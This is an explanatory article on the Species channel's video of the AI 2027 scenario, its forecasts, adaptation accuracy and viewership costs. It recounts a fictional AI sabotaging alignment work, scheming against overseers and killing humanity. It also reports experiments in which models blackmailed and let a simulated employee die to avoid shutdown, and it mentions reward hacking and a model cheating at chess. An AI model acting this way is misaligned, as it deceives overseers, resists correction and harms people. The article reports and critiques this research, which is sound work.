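# The Species | Documenting AGI video of the AI 2027 scenario

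## The AI 2027 forecast and the channel that filmed it

"AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover" is a 37-minute YouTube video that Drew Spartz's channel, Species | Documenting AGI, released in mid-2025. It retells *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of progress in artificial intelligence that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, published that April. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes (an "AI takeover") and kill almost everyone. The video had about 2.9 million views by late August 2025.

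AI in Context, a channel of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, released a second film of the same scenario, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", within weeks of this one. *AI 2027: Fact or Fiction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the two side by side. They are easy to confuse because their lengths are similar (35 and 37 minutes).

### Who wrote AI 2027, and what happens in it

The scenario has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. He is known as a forecaster largely for "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post that predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before ChatGPT. It also wrongly predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research, and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard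 student, worked out the computing and security forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group asked what would happen next, period by period, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

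The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer on their own. They are impressive in demonstrations but often fail in use. The leading American company is called OpenBrain, a made-up name that avoids singling out a real company, and its main Chinese rival is DeepCent, also made up. OpenBrain's public model in late 2025, Agent-0, took about fifty times as much computation to train as GPT-4. OpenBrain then builds its next models to be good at AI research above all, so that each one speeds up work on its successor, and the rest of the plot depends on this bet.

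AI 2027 expresses AI's effect on research as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which is progress from better methods rather than more hardware. In early 2026, Agent-1 gives a multiplier of 1.5, so a week of research yields what would otherwise have taken a week and a half. Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3 in January 2027. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, ostensibly because it is dangerous but mainly to use it for research. The safety team finds that the model might be able to hack into servers and survive there if it escaped. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. China has by then begun merging its AI research into a single effort around DeepCent, and the theft brings it close enough to the United States that fear of losing the race affects every later American decision about safety.

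Agent-3 follows in March, after two technical advances. The first lets the model reason in long strings of numbers instead of text, which passes far more information from one step to the next but means people can no longer simply read the reasoning. In the second, a model uses a great deal of computation to reach good answers, then developers train a new version to reach them with less, and the cycle repeats. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. The overall pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because writing code is just one of the things that limit research. By June the multiplier is 10. In July OpenBrain announces that it has built artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini. Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human.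 With 300,000 copies running, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. AI 2027 attributes this to training. OpenBrain mostly rewards the model for succeeding at hard tasks, and it can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. Otherwise, a claim that only looks honest scores as well as an honest one. The resulting system aims to advance research and gain influence, and it treats its rules roughly as a profit-minded executive treats regulation. Agent-4 plans to make the next model, Agent-5, loyal to it.

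OpenBrain uses Agent-4's predecessor, Agent-3, to monitor it. Agent-3 finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks (research meant to give AI systems the intended goals) when random noise is added to them, which is what one would expect if Agent-4 had been subtly sabotaging that work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect a good deal of thinking about deception and takeover. This evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. The safety team asks for Agent-4 to be shelved, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and in October 2027 a joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to shelve it.

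In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around a single aim, making the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027 the company has superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task, and politicians and generals increasingly rely on Agent-5's advice. China, frightened, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President declines. In 2028 both countries let their AIs direct a military build-up and an economy of robots that build more robots. The American and Chinese systems, each misaligned in its own way, privately reach an agreement, and in 2029 they propose a peace deal under which a common successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 waits until it no longer needs people. In mid-2030 it kills most of humanity with biological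 weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

The slowdown ending starts from the same meeting, but the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, then questions isolated copies about their past research. The copies contradict each other, and the company shuts the model down. With dozens of outside researchers, it builds Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English, so any plotting it attempts shows up in its written thoughts. Safer-1 speeds up research only twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the President gives OpenBrain the computing power of rival companies, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. The next model, Safer-2, has the goals its makers intended. This ending also includes a deal with China. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast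 interview of August 2026, Lifland said that the Chinese AI is misaligned in this ending too, but the American one is not. Humans stay in charge, but a small committee of executives and officials directs the most powerful technology in existence. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* describes this outcome as utopia "(sort of)".

### How confident the authors were

AI 2027 is a forecast written as one concrete story. Each added detail lowers the odds that events will match such a story, so its authors may think it more likely than any other single story without thinking it probable. On AXRP, Lifland said the team aimed to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. For large questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved, the team tried to write down what it thought most likely. It then filled in smaller details that it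 knew were unlikely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the kind of goals that the AIs end up with.

A writer who always picks the likeliest next month will never include an extraordinary event, even when at least one is likely over the whole scenario. If the chance of such an event is 3 percent each month, the chance of at least one over thirty months is about 60 percent. Lifland thought the team had, if anything, included too few surprises.

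Lifland said the team wrote a story because people often spoke of AI takeover without working through what it would look like, and a concrete version gives others something definite to dispute. The team also wanted a wide readership, and a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument and is easier to finish. They added the second, slowdown ending partly to keep readers from thinking they were surer of doom than they were. It was also an exercise in describing success, which was discouraging because the team could not make the geopolitics believable in a version where humanity had enough time to solve alignment comfortably. The slowdown ending therefore depends on a few months' work turning out to be enough.

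Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, the blog post that accompanied the release, that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the point at which AI research by AI becomes a runaway process) moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, and because changing it would have been a nuisance. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A hypothetical forecaster might give 10 percent to 2026, 25 percent to 2027, 20 percent to 2028, 15 percent to 2029, 10 percent to 2030 and 20 percent to all later years. The mode is 2027, but the running total is only 35 percent at the end of 2027 and passes 50 percent during 2028, so the median is 2028. This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year but still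 thinks the event will probably happen in a different one.

Other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, faster than about four in five of the futures the team had in mind. *AI 2027* warns that events in 2027, the year in which AI goes from automating most research engineering to outclassing everyone, might run up to five times slower or faster than it describes. Many readers evidently still took the title as a prediction, because in November 2025 the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", repeating that 2027 had been the modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

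### The forecast after publication

The authors' expectations moved later, then earlier again. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives these figures and compares the scenario's first months with events. Progress on measurable quantities had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July 2026 as more data came in. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

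Individual predictions varied considerably around the average. AI 2027 predicted that models would score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted. If progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's speed, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power to slow, which moved the transition in their model to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

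In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define that milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further shortening of timelines.

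The large change came on November 10, 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. The post converted this estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive on the team, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

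This does not contradict the grading, because the grading averaged many measures and the November post depended on one. It does reverse one finding from February, when the authors judged that AI's contribution to research was behind schedule. The new forecast relies heavily on METR's report, and METR's range for the overall acceleration was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published in haste and said that their modeling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

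### Species | Documenting AGI

The channel, Species | Documenting AGI, was small and fairly new when Spartz filmed the scenario. A copy of its page from late August 2025 shows fifteen videos, nine of them older than the AI 2027 video. Those nine run from about seven to twenty minutes and mix news with warning, with titles such as "Researchers Caught Their AI Model Trying to Escape", "Why Everyone Suddenly Believes in AGI by 2029" and "The Dangerous Rise of AI Girlfriends". The AI 2027 video was nearly twice as long as the longest of them and departed from the channel's usual format.

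In a comment on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, Spartz argued that making successful videos takes a great deal of skill. Spartz wrote that creators normally need years to gain any traction on YouTube, and that views are so unevenly distributed that a video 10 percent better than its competitors may get ten times as many. The comment answered a doubt about how much skill was needed for a proposed AI safety channel on TikTok, which hoped to reach ten million people. Spartz gave the project $2,000 in two donations. This suggests that Spartz wants AI safety in front of a mass audience whoever makes the videos, although a comment on another creator's plans is indirect evidence of what Spartz wants from Species. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch counted about a year of Spartz's time in Species and listed it among the channels that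 earn money from their videos.

The channel sped up after its AI 2027 video, publishing five more in roughly two months, and then settled into a steadier pace. *Species*, an entry in the directory Social Discovery, lists ten videos between October 2025 and May 2026 and gives an average length of 18 minutes. The directory says the channel covers AI research and reporting, with an emphasis on harms and worst cases, and titles such as "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown" fit that description.

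The channel presents five of its videos as accounts of an AI takeover or a war between AIs, and only one directly retells AI 2027.

| Video | Released | Text behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover | Mid-2025 | *AI 2027* |
| How AI Takeover Could Happen In 2 Years: A Scenario | About July 2025 | Probably a story by Joshua Clymer |
| The Self-Replicating Army: The Other AI Takeover Scenario | August 2025 | Unknown |
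| POV: What You Would See During an AI Takeover | October 2025 | Promotes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; adaptation unconfirmed |
| The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War - A Realistic Scenario | May 2026 | Unknown |

The evidence that Clymer, an AI safety researcher, was the source is the video's title, which is almost identical to that of a short story Clymer published in early 2025. The October video's source is less clear. It could be an adaptation of the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but it might promote the book without using its plot.

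## How closely the video follows the report

Some people know AI 2027 only through videos about it. The organizers of *AI 2027: Fact or Fiction?*, a discussion event, asked participants to read the full report or watch one of three "video summaries", including the Species video. Participants who chose that video relied on Spartz for an accurate account of the scenario.

Neither a transcript nor a source list for the video is readily available, so a point-by-point comparison is not possible. It is unclear whether Spartz kept the report's dates and its figures for computing power and research speed. It is also unclear how the narration explains Agent-4's misalignment and its discovery, and whether or how it covers the committee's 6–4 vote, the second ending and the killing of humanity in mid-2030. The remaining evidence is the video's title, its length, part of its description and two later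 videos that appear to advertise it. Transcripts of the later videos are available and show how Spartz adapts other people's work.

The video's description opens with "Original scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander et al." and the start of a link, according to a snippet on the web page *AI Takeover*, which collects video descriptions. The same page has the description of "How AI Takeover Could Happen In 2 Years", which credits the original to Joshua Clymer, as the video's title had suggested, and recommends his version for its greater depth. The description of "POV: What You Would See During an AI Takeover" recommends "the full book". Spartz seems to routinely send viewers to the original.

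### What fits into 37 minutes

Spartz must have cut or condensed about two-thirds of the text of *AI 2027* with its race ending, even if the video skips the slowdown ending. That text is about 121,000 characters on the web page, or roughly 20,000 words. The video lasts 37 minutes and 45 seconds, which would hold about 6,600 words at the pace of the channel's later video about job losses. That video has 2,853 words of narration in 16 minutes and 19 seconds, or about 175 words a minute.

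The explanatory boxes in *AI 2027* are the easiest parts to cut because the story makes sense without them. The authors express much of their doubt there. In one, they explain that their forecast through 2026 extends existing trends and is much better grounded than anything after it. In another, they compare guessing the strategy of an AI smarter than any human to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. They also concede that the first AIs to automate research might still reason in readable English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

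In a box on persuasion in its race ending, AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 wins over officials through ordinary lobbying, and according to the box, the plot would work even if it were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. A viewer who hasn't read the box could easily dismiss the takeover as depending on a kind of hypnosis.

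The web page has five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security. Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many people had missed them, although they make the scenario more than a "cool story". If readers of the website missed them, people who only watched a video of the scenario probably never heard of them.

The figures are also easy to misstate in a short retelling. OpenBrain's multiplier of 10 in June 2027 applies only to algorithmic progress, which is about half of the total. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so overall progress is about five times as fast as normal. A narrator who said that AI was improving ten times as fast would double the report's figure.

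Some of the authors' corrections came too late for Spartz to use. The video was listed as two months old on the Species page in late August 2025. In July, the authors added a note saying that updates to their forecast had pushed the median for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half, and they added the note about the title in November. But Spartz could have mentioned Kokotajlo's median of 2028, which Alexander's launch post had given in April. Another adaptation, BBC World Service's *AI2027*, changes the date of the extinction to 2035, according to its chapter list, about five years later than in the report.

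### "A realistic scenario of AI takeover"

The authors' own title gives a year and no outcome. Spartz's subtitle adds an outcome, and an opinion about how seriously to take it.

The outcome occurs in only one of the two endings. On the website, readers choose which way the committee's vote goes. The slowdown ending, in which humans keep control, is about 22,000 characters longer than the other, but the video's title doesn't mention it.

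Spartz's choice has some support in how *AI 2027* was written, though. Its authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same meeting and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. So the video's title refers to the ending they considered the more natural continuation. Other people have summarized the report in the same way. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted Kokotajlo's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced *AI 2027* as a path to AGI by 2027 "and AI takeover by 2030". A user of the discussion site Lemmy shared a link to the report under the heading "AI 2027 - A realistic scenario of AI takeover", which is almost exactly the video's title. It isn't clear which came first.

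"Realistic" is a stronger word than "possible", because it implies that a sensible person should plan for the scenario, not just that nobody can rule it out. Here, too, it would be odd to fault Spartz for repeating what the forecasters said about their own forecast. On AXRP, Lifland said the team had wanted to write "a scenario that we believe is realistic for AGI and superintelligence". The introduction to *AI 2027* describes the story as "our best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as the goal.

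But the same introduction also describes the story as "one of many possible futures", a caveat missing from the video's title. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, called the scenario "unrealistically smooth" because any real period of thirty months would bring wars, scandals or strange new laws, which can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. Adding a few such shocks would make the story more like real history but less probable.

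A "realistic" story can be either lifelike or likely to happen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the report, wrote of "flourishes that remind me of a thriller" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, and quoted the report's passage about a troubled President who wonders whether the AIs are on America's side. A film's narration, music and pictures will probably make such scenes even more vivid, but they don't make the events more likely.

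The phrase is also common in video titles. Spartz used "A Realistic Scenario" again in May 2026 for a video about a civil war between AIs, and *AI Takeover* lists videos called "72-Hour AI Takeover: A Realistic Scenario" and "The Most Realistic AI Takeover Scenario (91% Accurate So Far)". Because so many videos share this wording, viewers can't learn much from it about how likely Spartz thinks the scenario is. The title fairly describes what the authors were trying to do, but it is a poor guide to how probable they thought the result was.

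Spartz's later advertisements go further. One video ends by recommending "the most detailed evidence-based takeover scenario ever written by actual AI researchers", and another ends by promising an explanation, based on a famous report, of "exactly how a superintelligent AI takeover might happen". Both descriptions fit AI 2027 better than anything else the channel has filmed. The word "might" keeps some of the report's caution, but "exactly" is hard to reconcile with AI 2027, whose authors wrote that they had set themselves an impossible task.

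### How Spartz turned an essay into a story

The two videos with available transcripts are only indirect evidence about the AI 2027 video. They came out after it, on the same channel and within about a year, but one was based on a series of essays and the other on an experiment. AI 2027 was already a story with characters and dates, so Spartz had less need to invent anything for that video.

Species' *Yes, AI Will Take Your Job. But What Happens NEXT Is Worse* adapts *The Intelligence Curse*, which the narrator introduces as a deeply researched report. *The Intelligence Curse* compares AI to oil. A state funded by oil revenue can neglect its people, because its income doesn't depend on their work. The narrator gives Venezuela, Congo and Nigeria as examples, and contrasts them with Taiwan and South Korea, which could grow rich only by feeding and educating their workers. If AI does all the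 work, every country could end up like the first three.

Most of the video is a story told in the second person. The viewer is the chief executive of a company with a thousand employees, and a salesman offers an AI agent that does a junior employee's work for a fifth of the cost. The executive wants to keep the staff, but competitors who replace theirs report higher earnings, and the board threatens to find someone more ruthless. The executive lays off half the junior staff, and later over 90 percent of those who remain. The managers lose their jobs next, and eventually an AI runs the company while the executive keeps only the title. The executive's reluctance at every step shows how competition might force layoffs that nobody particularly wants.

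One of the dismissed workers is Alice, an invented character who shows what happens outside the company. She can't find a job, campaigns for a universal basic income, faces eviction and joins a march of 100,000 people that television barely covers. Unemployment passes 25 percent while the stock market sets records.

Afterwards the narrator steps out of the story and lists six things a viewer has to believe for it to work:

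- AI will keep improving until it passes human intelligence.
- Running such an AI will eventually cost less than paying a person.
- Companies will replace people with AI when this raises profits.
- Competition will force reluctant companies to do the same.
- Large corporations control the media and can suppress ideas they find destabilizing.
- Governments will serve AI companies once most tax revenue comes from them.

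The list of six items is a strength because skeptical viewers can see what to dispute. But the narrator then asks whether any of the six sounds implausible within five years, which is the wrong test because all six have to be true together. If each had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be about 26 percent. The true figure would be higher because they aren't independent: cheap AI makes the next two items much more likely. It would still be well below what a viewer might assume after finding each item plausible.

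The list also omits an assumption the story depends on, that displaced workers won't find new kinds of work. The narrator separately raises the objection that they will, and replies that AI is different because its developers explicitly want to replace all human labor. But that ambition doesn't show that the developers will succeed, or that people will have nothing left to sell.

### Did viewers learn that the murder was simulated?

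"It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown" retells an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. The narration appears in full in Playing in the World Game's blog post *AI’s go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025). Researchers gave 16 models from several companies a bland goal and access to a company's email. A model could learn from the messages that an employee named Kyle Johnson planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude and Gemini models blackmailed Johnson in over 95 percent of runs. In a second test, an employee was trapped in a server room as the oxygen fell, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Claude Opus canceled it more than half the time, and some other models did in over 90 percent of runs.

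Kyle Johnson and the server room were made up. LawAI, a think tank that studies law and artificial intelligence, says the tests took place in "simulated corporate environments". The narrator hints at this several times, referring to a "scenario", an "experimental sting operation" and, in the closing seconds, "a safe and controlled setting", but never tells viewers that the employee was fictional. "Sting operation" may mislead them, because the people in a police sting are real. A casual viewer could reasonably conclude that researchers had put a real worker in front of an AI to see what it would do.

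The title makes this worse, since nobody can literally attempt to murder a character in a prompt. In its defense, a model's choice is informative when the model doesn't know the situation is fictional, and that choice is what matters for safety. LawAI also wrote that nearly every model was willing to attempt "even murder", but its readers learn about the simulation in the next sentence.

The missing fact also affects the narrator's claim that the researchers "didn't even hint" at blackmail and used totally neutral prompts. The researchers didn't tell the models to blackmail anyone, but they wrote the emails and planted in them the affair and the deadline that the models "uncovered". The result shows what the models did when given both a threat and a means of blackmail, but it doesn't measure how often they would behave this way in an ordinary office.

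Later the narrator reports that Claude Opus used blackmail in 6.5 percent of cases when it believed it was in a test, and in 55 percent when it believed the situation was real. The video earlier gave a figure of over 95 percent for the same model, and the narrator doesn't explain the difference. The lower figures come from a separate analysis that sorted the runs by what the model had written about whether it was being tested.

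### Additions, errors, simplifications and cuts

The video has a public list of sources, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, which seems to use an earlier title of the video. The list has 25 entries with time stamps that match on-screen callouts. Thirteen of them lead to Anthropic's report or its appendix, often with page numbers, which makes the video easier to check than those of most YouTube channels.

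The first problem is that the video adds claims to the report without sources. The narrator says the "godfathers of AI" endorsed Anthropic's results, but the source list has no entry for this. It includes talks by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are often called that, but both are dated 2024, before the experiment. A statistic about drone casualties in Ukraine has no source either. The narrator presents both claims as facts, whereas Alice is part of what the video says is a scenario.

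There are also two plain errors, neither of which changes the argument. The narrator attributes the words "completely pivot" to OpenAI's o3 model before it cheats at chess, but the quotation comes from an older OpenAI model, o1-preview. The jobs video describes unemployment of nearly 12 percent as the worst since the Great Depression, but the American rate reached 14.8 percent in April 2020.

A third error matters more because it concerns how AI systems learn. The narrator compares a model in training to a student with a teacher AI that marks its answers "without humans intervening to check the answers". The source given for the student comparison is a 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, whose method depends on human checks. People compare a small sample of examples of a system's behavior, and a second model learns to predict their judgments and supplies the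 reward.

Spartz's simplifications are easier to defend. The jobs video supports its claim about AI companies' aims by quoting two words from OpenAI's charter, "outperform humans". The charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the shortened quotation is blunter but doesn't misrepresent what OpenAI is trying to build.

The murder video explains misalignment through reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In one example, a program asked to design the fastest creature produced a very tall one that fell over. AI 2027's account of Agent-4 is based on the same idea.

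The video and AI 2027 differ more on shutdown. The narrator argues that any AI that plans ahead will resist being switched off, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. In AI 2027, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, since it happens constantly in their ordinary work. Only the collective tries to preserve itself, and it can outlive any copy the way a company can outlive any employee.

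The video's most consequential cut is to OpenBrain's safety work. Near the end, the narrator describes the AI companies' safety plan as trusting "dumber AIs to snitch on the smarter AIs", and adds that this is seriously the plan. In AI 2027, monitoring by weaker models is only one of OpenBrain's six safety efforts. The others include probes that look for signs of deception inside the model, and staged situations that tempt it to misbehave. The monitoring also partly succeeds, because the weaker Agent-3 catches Agent-4.

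## How many people watched, for how long and at what cost

In its first two months, the AI 2027 video was by far the most popular on its channel. A copy of the Species | Documenting AGI page from August 27, 2025 shows 2.86 million views for the video, more than the combined 2.67 million for the eleven other videos with counts on the page. Those eleven had between 16,000 and 670,000 views each.

The channel had begun to grow before the AI 2027 video. "Why Everyone Suddenly Believes in AGI by 2029", released about two months earlier, had 670,000 views, while the four oldest videos with view counts had fewer than 80,000 each. The five videos after AI 2027 had between 30,000 and 610,000 views, though the least viewed had been out for only three days. At least over that summer, AI 2027 looks more like a single large success than the start of a lasting increase in audience.

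Species had 73,400 subscribers on the same date and 224,000 by early December. A Manifund grant proposal from around January 2026 gives a count of 257,000, and *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, a June 2026 post, gives 300,000. Much of this growth probably came from a later video, "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown", which the directory entry *Species* dates to October 1, 2025.

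An automatically generated page of video listings shows 10.8 million views for the "Attempted Murder" video by about May 2026. Such pages are poor evidence, but a comment on *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), a study of AI safety videos, also suggests that the video drew a large audience. The commenter linked to a recent video by Spartz that was "doing really well, better than the AI 2027 video from AI in Context". The link matches the address that Playing in the World Game gives for the "Attempted Murder" video. The commenter may have meant its early pace rather than its total, but the AI in Context film already had several million views, so Spartz's own AI 2027 video was probably not the most watched on his channel for long.

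### From views to minutes

A view count doesn't distinguish someone who leaves after a minute from someone who stays to the end. Marcus Abramovitch, who directs grants to charitable projects, and Austin Chen wanted a measure of attention that donors could compare across channels. They started with viewer minutes, each of which is one minute that one person spends watching:

Viewer minutes = views × video length × average share watched

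A script collected the views and lengths from YouTube. After talking to creators, Abramovitch assumed that viewers watched 33 percent of a video, but used creators' own records when they sent them. The first guess for Species was 50 percent. Spartz replied that 30 to 35 percent was more realistic, then supplied the raw data. Abramovitch also used this data to improve the estimates for videos of different lengths.

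If viewers watched an average of 33% of the 37.75-minute AI 2027 video, its 2.86 million views add up to about 36 million viewer minutes, or 594,000 hours. This may be too high, because Spartz's range is for a channel whose videos mostly run for 10 to 20 minutes, and people tend to watch a smaller share of longer videos. Each percentage point less would lower the total by about 1.1 million minutes.

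| Average share watched | Minutes per view | Total viewer minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 13.2 | 37.8 million |
| 33% | 12.5 | 35.6 million |
| 29% | 10.9 | 31.3 million |
| 20% | 7.6 | 21.6 million |
| 12% | 4.5 | 13.0 million |

The 29 percent row is probably the best guess, because that is the average for the AI in Context film, which tells the same story at nearly the same length. The lowest row uses a figure from Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and podcasts. Trazzi objected in the comments that 33 percent was far too high for podcasts, since viewers of Trazzi's most popular podcasts watched 12 percent on average.

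If viewers watched 33 percent of the video on average, at most a third of the views, about 940,000, can have run all the way through. That would require everyone else to have left immediately, so the real number must be lower. If Spartz kept the report's order of events, most viewers stopped watching before the AI takeover in the title was complete.

### What the channel cost and earned

Spartz told Abramovitch that the channel's videos had cost $100,000 altogether. Abramovitch added about a year of Spartz's time at $100,000, for a total of $200,000. The study counts unpaid work as a cost because creators could be earning money elsewhere, and because few will work unpaid forever. It subtracts advertising and sponsorship income from the cost.

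The AI 2027 video's own cost is not available. Dividing its viewer minutes by the entire $200,000 gives 178 minutes per dollar, which is too low because the money also paid for the rest of the channel. Applying the 33 percent share to all twelve videos with known view counts gives about 52 million minutes, or 260 per dollar before subtracting any income. About two-thirds of those minutes came from the AI 2027 video, so the channel's good result depended heavily on one release.

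For comparison, Abramovitch calculated that paying people the world's average wage, about $6 an hour, to watch would buy 10 viewer minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video or running a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8. Species did much better than all three, even though the last two figures leave out the cost of making the video.

Advertising probably covered a small part of the video's cost. In the comments, Spartz recalled earning roughly $7 per 1,000 views on "my longest video of 40 minutes" and $4 on the shortest, of 10 minutes. Judging by length, the longest is almost certainly the AI 2027 video, which was more than ten minutes longer than anything else on the channel in August. Spartz was speaking loosely, though, since the channel has a video of under seven minutes. At $7 per 1,000, 2.86 million views would have earned about $20,000. Spartz said sponsors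 usually pay five to ten times the advertising rate, but it isn't clear whether the AI 2027 video had a sponsor.

Other creators disputed the study's figures for their own work. Trazzi said the estimate of viewer minutes for the TikTok clips was too low by a factor of ten. Correcting it raised the result from 18 viewer minutes per dollar to 160. Trazzi also wanted to count only the four weeks that a grant had paid for, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch insisted on counting all thirteen weeks of work, and pointed out that the same rule had hurt Species "quite severely".

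Robert Miles, probably the best-known AI safety YouTuber, had a larger complaint. Abramovitch had estimated Miles's costs at $1 million over ten years, but Miles could find only about $300,000 in grants. The study also left out Miles's popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. Miles calculated that the two errors together made his work look at least twelve times less cost-effective than it was. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up.

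The numbers for Species are more reliable than most because Spartz supplied both the costs and the viewing data. But Species' rank also depends on the other channels' numbers, and some of those were wrong by more than the gaps between channels.

### The AI in Context film

AI in Context's "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" reached a larger audience than Spartz's video. In September 2025, about two months after its release, it had roughly 4.5 million views, judging from its cost and views per dollar in one reader's analysis of the study's data. By December it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing. About 4 percent of views led to a like, and likes made up 97.3 percent of all likes and dislikes.

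Abramovitch reported that the AI in Context film cost about $126,000, of which $50,750 was direct spending and the rest was staff time. The film's makers later put the total at about $160,000. At that total, an hour of viewing cost 11 cents, or about 525 viewer minutes per dollar. This is twice the rough figure of 260 for Species, but the AI in Context film had several more months to gain views after spending on it ended. Spartz's video must also have gained views after August.

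The film had some advantages that Spartz's video probably lacked. A professional crew shot it over three days, and the charity behind it announced it in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people. Even so, its makers had expected only 15,000 to 50,000 views. Their next long film, about the Grok chatbot's "MechaHitler" episode, took similar staff time and had similar production values. It had 2.7 million views by December and cost 39 cents per hour of viewing.

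On both channels, the AI 2027 video did far better than the videos around it. The scenario itself may have been part of the attraction. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, the page that presents the film, mentions that Vice President JD Vance said he had read the report and that a *New York Times* columnist had interviewed Kokotajlo. Spartz's video came out in the same months and could benefit from the same publicity. Two channels are too few to separate the appeal of the story from the skill of the filmmakers.

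### Adjusting the minutes for quality

A minute of attention from a bored passer-by might be worth less than a minute from a student choosing a career. Abramovitch therefore multiplied viewer minutes by three ratings:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa rates the audience. A person picked at random from the world scores 1, and people with more influence, money or relevant talent score higher. Abramovitch gave every channel at least 2, because anyone watching YouTube has internet access and spare time.

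Qf, the fidelity of the message, covers both how important the message is and how well viewers receive it. It is measured against an average Robert Miles video, so a video scores 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of his.

Qm measures how well the message agrees with the rater's own values, from −1 to 1. In Abramovitch's example, the rater most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and cares half as much about persuading them to support a pause in AI development. That rater would give a video calling for a pause a score of 0.5.

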